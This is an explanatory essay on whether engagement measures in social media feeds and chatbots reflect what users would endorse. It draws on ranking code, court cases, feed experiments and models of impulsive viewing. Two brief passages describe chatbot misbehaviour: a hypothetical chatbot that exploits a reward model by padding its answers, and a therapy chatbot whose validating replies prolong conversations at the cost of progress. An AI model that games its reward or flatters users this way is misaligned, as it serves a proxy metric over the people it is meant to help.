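# Do engagement measures in recommender systems and chatbots track what users endorse?

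## How feeds and chatbots turn behaviour into a measure of value

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each person from a collection too large to look through. These systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video on video sites and suggest films on streaming services. A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Companies that run either kind of product regularly have to decide whether one version serves people better than another. They can't measure this directly, but they have records of what people did.

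Engagement is any recorded action by a user on an item or in a conversation, such as a click, a like, watch time or a further message. A company that treats engagement as a sign of how good its product is for users relies on a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, which nobody measures. People disagree about how well engagement matches what users would endorse on reflection, and much of the disagreement depends on how engagement is counted.

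### How a feed orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the default timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user does not follow. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it and so on. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

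The order comes from a single number per post, the ranking score. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(reply) + w₃ × p(long view) + …

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same weighted sum for Instagram's feed, though the version in use there also multiplies some groups of terms. Besides predicted actions, most platforms put substantial weight on scores for an item's quality, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. The report adds that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

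The weights matter as much as the predictions. In this invented case two posts compete for the top of one person's feed:

| | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of a long view | 10% | 20% |
| Score with weights 1, 1 and 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Score with weights 1, 5 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The photo wins under the first set of weights and loses under the second. Only the weight on replies has increased, and the order flips once it passes 2. Real weights can be far more uneven. Bekavac and Mayer recount that after X's first code release, in 2023, an analyst reported weights from its documentation under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Outsiders could not confirm which weights X was using in 2025, because the company set many of them outside the published code. Kumari reports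 in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that a larger release in August 2026 includes parameters that weigh the signals.

A predicted like also reflects the viewer's habits. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the prediction and the rate at which the viewer had liked posts before, so a high prediction can mean that the post is good or just that the viewer often likes posts.

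A feed needs weights that set how much each action counts, for example that a reply is worth five likes. At Instagram, an automated search sets these weights by testing them on live traffic and favouring those that do best on a few headline metrics. This only moves the choice of what to value from the weights to the headline metrics.

### Four levels at which a metric can be the goal

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which it could be true. The lowest is the ranking score, which is used every time someone opens the app and includes ingredients such as the predicted probability of a click. The second is the launch test. If an engineer raises the weight on replies, for example, a random group of users gets the new weight for one to two weeks, and the company compares their clicks and impressions (items displayed)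 with those of other users before it decides on a release. The third is team goals, which run over six to twelve months. The company checks these against a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the older version so that slow effects have time to appear. The highest is company goals, such as revenue, the number of daily users, or the share of impressions that go to rule-breaking posts.

These levels can give conflicting results. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. A short launch test judged on watch time alone could therefore have led YouTube to reject a change that the longer comparison favoured.

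The longer comparisons usually look at retention, which is whether a user comes back over days, weeks or months. Companies want to know which weights in the ranking score produce the most retention, but the workshop found no agreed method for working this out. Experiments have to be large and long, which limits how many combinations of weights anyone can try, and logs of past behaviour mix the effect of the weights with unseen differences between users. Retention has the advantage of covering a longer period than a click, but it is still a count of behaviour, collected without asking users anything.

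### What chatbot developers count

A feed selects from existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so it has no list of posts to score. The closest equivalent to a ranking score is used during training. A developer shows a person two replies to the same message and asks which is better, then uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score. In the standard method, the gap between two scores corresponds to the odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Further training then shifts the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The people who compare the replies are often paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions and don't experience the consequences of following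 the advice.

Users rate chatbot replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These resemble the like button on a feed, except that other people can see a like, while only the developer sees a thumbs up or down. Each press rates the whole reply, including its tone, length and accuracy, and users usually press before they can find out whether the answer was right. Users also choose when to press. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this kind of selection on feeds, where a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most of the engagement, and chatbots have the same problem.

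Conversation length, in messages or minutes, is the chatbot counterpart of watch time, but it is harder to interpret. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and leaves after one reply has had good service. Someone who sends nine messages may be enjoying a discussion of Roman history, or may be rephrasing the same request because the program keeps getting it wrong. A developer who counted only messages would score both nine-message conversations the same and treat the egg question as a failure.

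Feeds and chatbots both measure retention by counting return visits. The count is the same whether a person returns to a chatbot because last week's answer worked, because asking it has become a habit, because they have grown attached to it, or because it is the only one their employer pays for.

### What "what users want" can mean

Suppose a person scrolls through short videos until one in the morning, says when asked that the videos were good, and wishes over breakfast that they had slept. Their revealed preference, inferred from what they did, was for another video over sleep. Their stated preference, which they report when asked, favours the videos. Their endorsed preference is what they would stand by, for their own use, when informed and reflecting. It was probably to stop at eleven, but nobody can observe an endorsed preference directly. The wish at breakfast and the verdict on the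 videos are both evidence about it. Both can be sincere, since a person can like the videos and still regret staying up to watch them.

Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them, can differ from what they endorse. The late night may have done this person good if the videos eased a miserable week, even though they would not endorse it. Someone who on reflection endorses sleeping four hours a night may still be harmed by it.

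User models commonly infer what people value from how they behave. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, call this a revealed-preference assumption and compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping the host would put the bowl somewhere else.

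Researchers cannot observe endorsement directly, so they use three kinds of evidence. The first is the item-level survey, a question about one specific item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Platforms typically survey a random sample of users, which avoids some of the selection that distorts likes, although the answers vary with the wording. The second is a later judgement, such as regret about an evening's use. It covers the whole session and its consequences, but hindsight and a bad mood can distort it. The third is a choice in which people give something up to change their own future use, such as giving up money to have a limit placed on an app. Unlike a survey answer, such a choice has something at stake, but it depends on how well people foresee their own behaviour. In the midnight case, the three could easily conflict, since the user might rate each video highly, regret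 the session in the morning, and still have no time limit in place by the following night.

### Why a good proxy can stop working

A proxy can agree fairly well with its target and still mislead once someone selects on it. In an invented example, six videos each have some value to the viewer, but some use cliffhangers that keep people watching for extra minutes without adding to that value.

| Video | Value to the viewer | Extra minutes from cliffhangers | Minutes watched |
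|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Across the six videos, minutes watched and value have a correlation of about 0.59. A feed that picked videos at random would deliver an average value of 3.8. Recommending the three videos with the most minutes watched would raise the average to 5.3, and recommending the top two would raise it to 5.5. Recommending only the top video, F, would deliver a value of 3, which is worse than picking at random, because F had the most minutes due to its cliffhangers.

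This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's familiar wording of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too sweeping, since selecting the top three videos did help.

How far selecting on a measure improves the true goal depends on the measure's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal weakens among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. If huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, selecting harder eventually harms the goal. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the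 weak form, the goal only stops improving. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the correlation disappears but the goal keeps rising, so the loss of correlation alone doesn't prove harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide for the dangerous case, in which the measure's errors are large, frequent and unrelated to the goal. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing more narrowly than about the top half can already backfire. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows 20 posts out of 1,700 candidates is choosing roughly the top 1%. Nobody has established that engagement has errors of this kind, so the guide shows only how bad things could be.

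Selecting hard on a proxy can also push a system into conditions where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal doesn't hold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, as distinct from regressional Goodhart, which arises wherever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical chatbot case. If longer answers were better in all the replies a reward model learned from, the model would score length as quality, and a chatbot trained against it could keep lengthening its answers well past the point where more words helped anyone. On a feed, people who make posts can worsen the problem by learning what the score favours and supplying it. The administrators of some popular Facebook pages did this by reposting copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

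None of this settles how far engagement differs from endorsement, and people who accept every definition above still fall into four camps. Some hold that behaviour remains the best evidence of what people want, because acting takes time and attention while answering a question takes almost none. Others argue that engagement can rise while users become worse off, because people often act on impulses they would not endorse. A third, more practical camp wants companies to use better measures, such as surveys and quality scores, to correct or replace engagement. The fourth doubts that endorsement can serve as a fixed standard, because what people endorse depends on when and how they are asked, and the feed or chatbot may itself change it.

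## The case that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want

Someone who says in a survey that they love documentaries may watch one a year and a cooking show every evening. People who trust behaviour would conclude that this person prefers cooking shows. They reason that viewers know their own interests better than a designer who has never met them. Watching also uses time that the viewer could have spent elsewhere, while answering a survey takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. Defenders of this view therefore treat a choice that a person repeats every day, while free to stop, as better evidence of what the person wants than anything they say.

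### From shopping to scrolling

The economist Paul Samuelson formalised this idea in 1938 and later named it revealed preference. He wanted a theory of demand that relied only on what an observer can see. If a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they reveal a preference for A over B. To be consistent, they should then never buy B when A is affordable. Concluding that A makes the shopper happier, or that they would stand by the purchase on reflection, requires a further assumption about why people choose as they do. The dispute over feeds is mostly about that assumption.

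Social media is usually free, so what users give up for it is less obvious. In 1965 the economist Gary Becker argued that every activity has a full price, which includes the value of the time it takes. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago, illustrates this with a $15 cinema ticket and a two-hour film. For someone who could have earned $20 an hour instead, the full price is $55. For a free app, the full price is the user's time plus the annoyance of advertisements.

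The brief uses this framework to value Facebook and Instagram from behaviour alone. Since 2013 Meta, which owns both, has shown no advertisements to a random group of new accounts. Users who see the normal number spend only about 2 minutes less per day on Facebook than users who see none. A payment of $0.70 a day for using Facebook less has the same effect, so the brief puts the daily cost of advertisements to a user at $0.70. It estimates that users still gain about $3.40 a day from Facebook and $2.10 from Instagram. Meta commissioned the research for an antitrust case. The figures also rest on the assumption that people adjust their use whenever it stops being worth their time. If people scroll past irritating advertisements out of habit, the 2-minute difference understates how much the advertisements bother them.

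Kleinberg and colleagues reject this assumption for real feeds, but they set out a case in which it would be correct. Suppose that each item is worth v to the viewer on average, and that the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the viewer still wants more. If the viewer makes every decision deliberately, they open the app only when v is at least W, and they see 1/(1 − q) items on average. The expected gain from a visit is then:

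gain = (v − W) / (1 − q)

With v at 1.2, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the average visit lasts 10 items and the viewer gains 2. If q rises to 0.95, the visit lasts 20 items and the gain is 4. Under these conditions, longer sessions mean happier users, and a platform that maximised session length would serve them well.

### Defenders in court

Testifying in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted a young user, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a "basic assumption" that people use a product more when it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*). He said Meta had once set goals for time spent but had moved to goals based on usefulness. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal milestones under which daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes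 per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia made a more detailed case for behaviour in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, argued that Meta was a monopolist that had let its apps get worse. It cited falling scores in surveys that asked users whether they were satisfied with Facebook and Instagram and whether the apps cared about them. The court found that the answers mostly followed news about the company. Scores rose when Zuckerberg announced he would give much of his wealth to charity, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. The judge compared the surveys to asking people how they feel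 about Exxon Mobil to learn how good its oil is.

The regulator also cited surveys in which users asked for more posts from friends. Facebook had tested this by showing some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time spent barely changed in either group. Instagram had also run a test in which a control group did not get Reels, its short videos recommended from strangers' accounts. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The judge concluded that Meta was giving customers what they wanted. He added that Reels earned Meta less money in the short term because they carried fewer advertisements, so the company had little reason to push them on people who didn't want them.

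The court had good reason to distrust surveys about Meta's reputation, but its reasoning applies only partly to questions about a single post, because the news is likely to affect those answers less. The friend-content test also assumes what it is supposed to show. A photo of a friend's new baby might take four seconds to look at and matter more to someone than a two-minute video. If people value friends' posts in that way, showing more of them could improve the feed without increasing the time people spend on it. The Reels result is stronger evidence, because opening the app and giving it up are separate decisions from watching one more video. Still, the court had to decide whether Meta held a monopoly, and it could do so without asking whether users would endorse their viewing on reflection.

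### What happened when platforms took the ranking away

The most direct experiments replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, did this for consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Over three months, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In a Facebook test from 2018, the drop was only 3% after ten days, but it was still growing when the test ended. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and researchers reported in 2022 that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where several platforms reported that both use and retention stayed lower for months or years. This persistence supports the view that behaviour is good evidence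 of what people want, because confusion about an unfamiliar feed should wear off.

These results come from older feeds that were quite unlike today's. The court found that by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest was video from strangers, so limiting a feed to followed accounts would now remove much more of what people watch.

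The older experiments also didn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. The chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety, while the ranked feeds used quality scores alongside predicted engagement. In the 2020 experiments, switching to chronological order raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Some people may have left because the posts got worse in ways that a quality score would have prevented. A chronological feed is also only one alternative, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, points out. Engagement ranking could beat it and still do worse than a feed built on surveys.

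*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, from an experiment run in 2023. The researchers paid almost 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

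The participants who started on the chronological feed pose a problem for inferring preferences from behaviour. They made up 24% of the sample, and since X's default was the algorithmic feed, most had presumably chosen the chronological one deliberately. Yet as a group they used X more once they were on the algorithmic feed, so their choice of feed and their amount of use suggest different preferences. Under Samuelson's theory, the choice of feed carries more weight because both options were available when people made it. Ordinary holdout experiments never offer that choice and only measure how long different people use whichever feed the company gives them.

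### Who decides if behaviour does not

Another argument for relying on behaviour, whatever these experiments show, is that overriding it is paternalistic. A company that shows people fewer celebrity videos than they would watch, because it thinks they would be better off, replaces their judgement with its own, and its staff must decide what is good for millions of strangers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Defenders of relying on behaviour add that the staff may have their own politics and tastes, and that users cannot easily see when these affect the feed.

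Asking users does not fully solve this, because someone has to choose the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, staff chose the question to fit what they had already decided about which posts to demote.

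The same objection applies to chatbot training when paid raters choose between replies on behalf of the people who will read them. Someone who trusts behaviour should give more weight to whether users come back or renew a subscription than to a thumbs up. Developers record a thumbs up as user behaviour, but pressing the button takes about as little effort as answering a survey.

Ranking by behaviour also requires someone's judgement, which is a problem for the paternalism argument. Staff choose the headline metrics and set the defaults that shape what people do. Meta found in 2021 that only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. For roughly a third of users, then, behaviour mainly reflected Meta's choice of default.

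Better controls would let people change their feeds without anyone overriding them. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than the follow button. A defender of behavioural evidence can take this as a sign that people are content, but some users must be avoiding the effort of changing their settings. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible controls, and young Instagram users told Meta that changing their notification settings was overwhelming.

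### Which premises hold up

The claim that people know their own interests is most convincing for tastes, since no designer can tell a stranger which jokes they should find funny. The claim is weaker for predictions, such as how someone will feel after an hour of short videos. It is weaker still for some uses of chatbots, since a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together is asking because they don't know.

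Automatic choices also undermine the premise that people show what they want by giving up time for it, since this holds only when they decide to give it up. When the next video starts by itself, the viewer has to act to stop it, so it is easier to keep watching, even if they know they would rather be asleep. In the full model by Kleinberg and colleagues, some items carry people straight on to the next without a decision, and longer sessions can then leave them worse off.

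Averaging behaviour over many occasions reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose someone wants to watch for 30 minutes each evening but often misjudges the time and watches for 10 minutes too many or too few. Over 100 evenings the errors roughly cancel, and the average is close to 30 minutes. If habit instead adds 20 minutes every evening, the average is 50 minutes, however many evenings are counted.

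Measuring behaviour over long periods seems to correct some mistakes. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that used fewer measures of quality to rank posts, which mainly let in more clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. Someone who defends behaviour as evidence can fairly answer many complaints about clicks by saying that the company should have waited longer before reading the results.

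Observing people's behaviour for longer gives better evidence of what they want only if they can leave for something they like better. They can to some extent, and the court noted that young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok grew. But TikTok also picks videos by predicting behaviour, so the move can't show whether those people would have preferred a feed that chose videos some other way. Past rankings can also influence later choices. In the X experiment, the algorithmic feed led people to follow new political accounts, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off.

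At the Los Angeles trial, Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he did not think it applied. He had assumed that people use something more if it is valuable, but Meta needs to infer value from use, which is safe only if little besides value raises use. A feed that selects posts for predicted engagement should increase use whether people are deliberately choosing better posts or the posts set off automatic scrolling. Both explanations predicted the drops of 20% and 38% under chronological feeds, so those drops give little reason to prefer either. The X experiment doesn't distinguish between them either, since Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing from switching the algorithm on or off. A better test would measure something for which the two explanations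 give different predictions, such as whether people who are free to plan ahead would choose to use the feed less.

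## The case that engagement can rise while users lose

People often complain that companies behind feeds have a reason to waste users' attention because they earn money from it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a problem would remain without this motive. In their model, a platform aims only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The full model, published in *Management Science* in 2024, extends the case of the fully deliberate viewer to people who sometimes continue without deciding to.

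### A viewer with two systems

The model treats one person as two decision-makers. A reflective system looks ahead and compares the feed with other uses of the time. An impulsive system reacts faster, and only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to the impulsive system, the person goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to leave.

The model keeps three quantities from the deliberate viewer: the average value of an item (v), the value of spending that time on something else (W), and the probability of still wanting more after each item (q, also called the span). It adds moreishness (p), the probability that an item triggers automatic consumption of the next one. "Moreish" is an informal British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

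A visit has two parts. The first is the same as for a deliberate viewer, with 1/(1 − q) items on average, or 5 when q is 0.8, and an average gain of v − W on each. The person would then like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to set off the impulsive system. There is a probability p of at least one unwanted item, p² of at least two, and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is the sum of these probabilities, p/(1 − p). Each one adds no value and costs W. Putting the two parts together gives:

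expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means how much better off the visit leaves the person, by the standards of their reflective system. The person also uses that system to decide whether to open the app, knowing how visits tend to go. If the expected utility is negative, they stay away.

With W at 1 and v at 2, the formulas give these results:

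| Span q | Moreishness p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | above 5/6 | no visit | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Raising moreishness from 0 to 5/6 doubles the average session from 5 items to 10 and reduces the user's gain to zero. Raising the span from 0.8 to 0.9 lengthens the average session by the same amount but doubles the gain. A company could not tell from average session length alone which change had occurred.

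Looking at the full distribution of session lengths doesn't solve this in general, because p and q affect length in the same way. When v is 4, a feed with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5 produces exactly the same distribution as a feed with those two numbers swapped. Both average 6 items, but utility is 14 with the longer span and only 2 with the higher moreishness. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for cases like this, in which designers care about a mental state and have to infer it from behaviour.

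The table also shows that as moreishness rises, sessions get steadily longer until the person abruptly quits altogether. A company that took long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would not expect this person to leave, because they would appear to be among its most satisfied users.

### What a platform can reach

Companies can set p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing things they can observe, such as the length of videos or the share of sports clips. Each choice produces some combination of p, q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold, after the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and similar shapes in higher dimensions. A platform that tests changes and keeps whatever lengthens sessions moves along this manifold without being able to observe it.

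They work through three simple manifolds. In the first, nothing is moreish and the platform can raise value and span together, so the content that produces the longest sessions is also the best for users.

In the second, the platform can change only moreishness, as in the first five rows of the table. Sessions are longest at a p of 5/6, where utility is zero. This would happen with other starting numbers too, because the platform can keep making sessions longer by adding moreishness until users gain nothing from a visit and any more would drive them away.

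In the third manifold, more moreish content is also more valuable, which is probably closer to ordinary experience. A funnier programme, for example, may be harder to switch off. Suppose that v equals 2 + p, with W at 1 and q at 0.8. Utility starts at 5 and climbs to about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions last about 6.2 items. Beyond that point, utility falls as sessions lengthen, until sessions peak at about 14.5 items and utility is again zero. Removing all moreish content would therefore make this viewer worse off, but less so than maximising engagement would. If value rose by less than 0.2 per unit of p, any moreishness would do harm.

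Both zeros depend on the platform being able to keep raising moreishness until users are about to leave. If the most moreish content in the table's example had a p of 0.5, maximising engagement would leave the user with a utility of 4 out of a possible 5. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement does little damage when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If p never exceeds 0.1, v always stays within 0.05 of 2, and visits to the best possible feed last 5 items, their bound limits the user's loss to about 0.73, compared with a best utility of about 5. They show that engagement and utility can diverge, but not how often they do, because they don't estimate p, q or v for any real feed.

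Mixing content can greatly shorten the unwanted part of a visit. A feed that draws at random from several sources has the weighted average of their p, q and v. If half the items have a p of 0.8 and the other half have a p of 0, the feed has a p of 0.4. The unwanted part of a visit then averages 0.67 items, compared with 4 if every item had a p of 0.8, because the person can leave as soon as one item fails to grip them.

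The number of options on the screen also matters. When viewers must pick the next video themselves, the choice interrupts the impulsive system, but a thumbnail can set it off again. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. Tests that maximise engagement will therefore tend to lead to more options than is best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct an exception in which extra options raise utility and reduce consumption, because people who expect to be drawn in become choosier.

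### Losses that need no lapse of self-control

In the model, the content that maximises engagement can be worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. The second reason applies even to someone who never acts on impulse. Suppose a person wants to fix a dripping tap, and W is 1. With a concise set of videos (v = 2, q = 0.8), they watch 5 and get a utility of 5. With a padded set (v = 1.3, q = 0.9), they watch 10 and get a utility of 3. Each padded video is still worth slightly more than the time it takes, so a person who is offered only the padded set is right to keep watching, even though the concise set would have been better for them.

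Padding may be a more natural worry for chatbots than moreishness, because users normally have to write a message to continue, which gives them a chance to stop. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) imagines an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges for each request. Shirali also imagines a therapy chatbot whose validating replies prolong the conversation and delay progress. Shirali attributes the length of these conversations to an impulsive system. Padding could explain the engineer's long conversation equally well, but the therapy case looks more like temptation.

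Engagement can also mislead because it records that people chose something without recording how much they got out of it. In a 2024 model of this problem by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, people visit a platform repeatedly and each time choose either the best of a few recommended items or something elsewhere. Most people prefer popular items, and a minority prefer niche ones. The platform doesn't know at first which group a person belongs to, but it can learn from their choices.

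Suppose a streaming service has 100 viewers and shows each of them two films every evening. Everyone gains 1 unit of value from watching a popular film. Twenty viewers would gain 6 from a niche film, and the other 80 never watch one. Viewers watch something on 90% of evenings, but for those 80 the rate drops to 85% when only one of the two films is popular.

| Films on offer | Films watched per evening | Total gain per evening |
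|---|---|---|
| Two popular films for everyone | 90 | 90 |
| One popular and one niche film for everyone | 86 | 176 |
| Two popular films for the 80, two niche films for the 20 | 90 | 180 |

A service that counts films watched has no reason to move away from two popular films. Trying a mix lowers its count by 4 films an evening, and once the service has learned everyone's tastes, the count only returns to 90, although the total gain would have doubled. Nobody in this example lacks self-control, and every viewer picks the better of the two films they see.

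Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar show that optimising for engagement can significantly reduce utility. They propose first showing each person a mix of popular and niche items to learn what they like. This raises utility substantially, even though the platform never measures utility. The more weight the platform puts on the future, the closer their policy comes to both the best achievable utility and the best achievable engagement. In the invented example, this is because a few evenings with 4 fewer films hardly matter over several years.

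Engagement is least informative about people who will settle for whatever the service offers, so whether a count of films would show the improvement depends on what niche viewers do when the service shows them only popular films. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper about an experiment at Netflix, includes a model in which engagement rises when the service directs people away from a popular default and towards their own best title. Some of them would otherwise have watched nothing. If the 20 niche viewers in the example watched a popular film on only half of evenings, the count would start at 82, and adding a niche film would immediately raise it to 86.

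### What visits reveal that session length hides

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive system can keep a person on the app but normally can't open it. The number of people who visit therefore says something about utility that the length of their sessions does not. Suppose v is 2, q is 0.8, and people's outside values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. The formulas then give these results for 100 people:

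| Moreishness p | People who visit | Items per visitor | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 6 | 467 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 9 | 367 |

A company that tracked only the average session would see an 80% improvement between the first row and the last, even though most people had left. If it tracked visits or total use, it would notice the problem.

This gives some support to people who trust behaviour, provided they look at the right behaviour. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, users with Reels opened the app more often and were less likely to give it up. In this model, moreishness alone would not produce that result. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's research laboratory, uses the probability that a user returns as a sign of longer-term satisfaction. But some visits don't begin with a decision. If a friend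 sends a link or a video appears inside another app, the impulsive system can take over before the reflective one acts.

Changes to an app's design can also help show which content is moreish. A reminder to take a break should have little effect on people who are still interested, but should prompt people who are staying only on impulse to leave. If many people leave after the reminder, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect, keeping people who are watching on impulse. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish.

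A company could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend and compare that with the time they spent. In the model, the difference is the unwanted part of the visit, p/(1 − p). Reducing it to zero isn't always the right goal, since a feed that nobody opened would also produce no unwanted use. In the third manifold, where moreish content was also more valuable, the best feed for the user still included about 1.2 unwanted items per visit.

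### Why the reflective system should count

The model measures utility only by the reflective system's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective set as the person's actual preferences and the impulsive set as something that gets in the way. They state this as an assumption and don't argue for it at length.

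The result depends a lot on how much that enjoyment counts. With a p of 0.8 in the original table, the 4 unwanted items lower the value of the visit by 4. If each also brought enjoyment worth 0.5, they would lower it by only 2, and the visit would be worth 3 instead of 1. If the enjoyment were worth 1 or more per item, moreishness would do no harm. A person who stays up late watching videos may well laugh at them, but the model doesn't count that enjoyment past the point where the reflective system would stop. The model's conclusion still holds if such pleasures have some value, as long as the unwanted items are worth less than the time they take.

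*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models each person as one decision-maker rather than two. Each item has an enrichment, which is its inherent value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the item with the highest weighted sum of the two. Suppose someone gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.8, while a quiz show with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7 scores 5.8, so the person watches the quiz show.

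Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else that people want to optimise. That makes the model more flexible, but someone still has to decide how to measure enrichment. Their method relies partly on ratings because they assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing one, though they allow that temptation may still affect ratings.

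Anwar and colleagues recount how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. They use the story to show that recommending worthy items is not enough if people will pick something more tempting. A sceptic could argue that the order may have reflected the sort of person the author wanted to be, and that leaving the film unwatched for four months was better evidence of what the author wanted on an ordinary evening.

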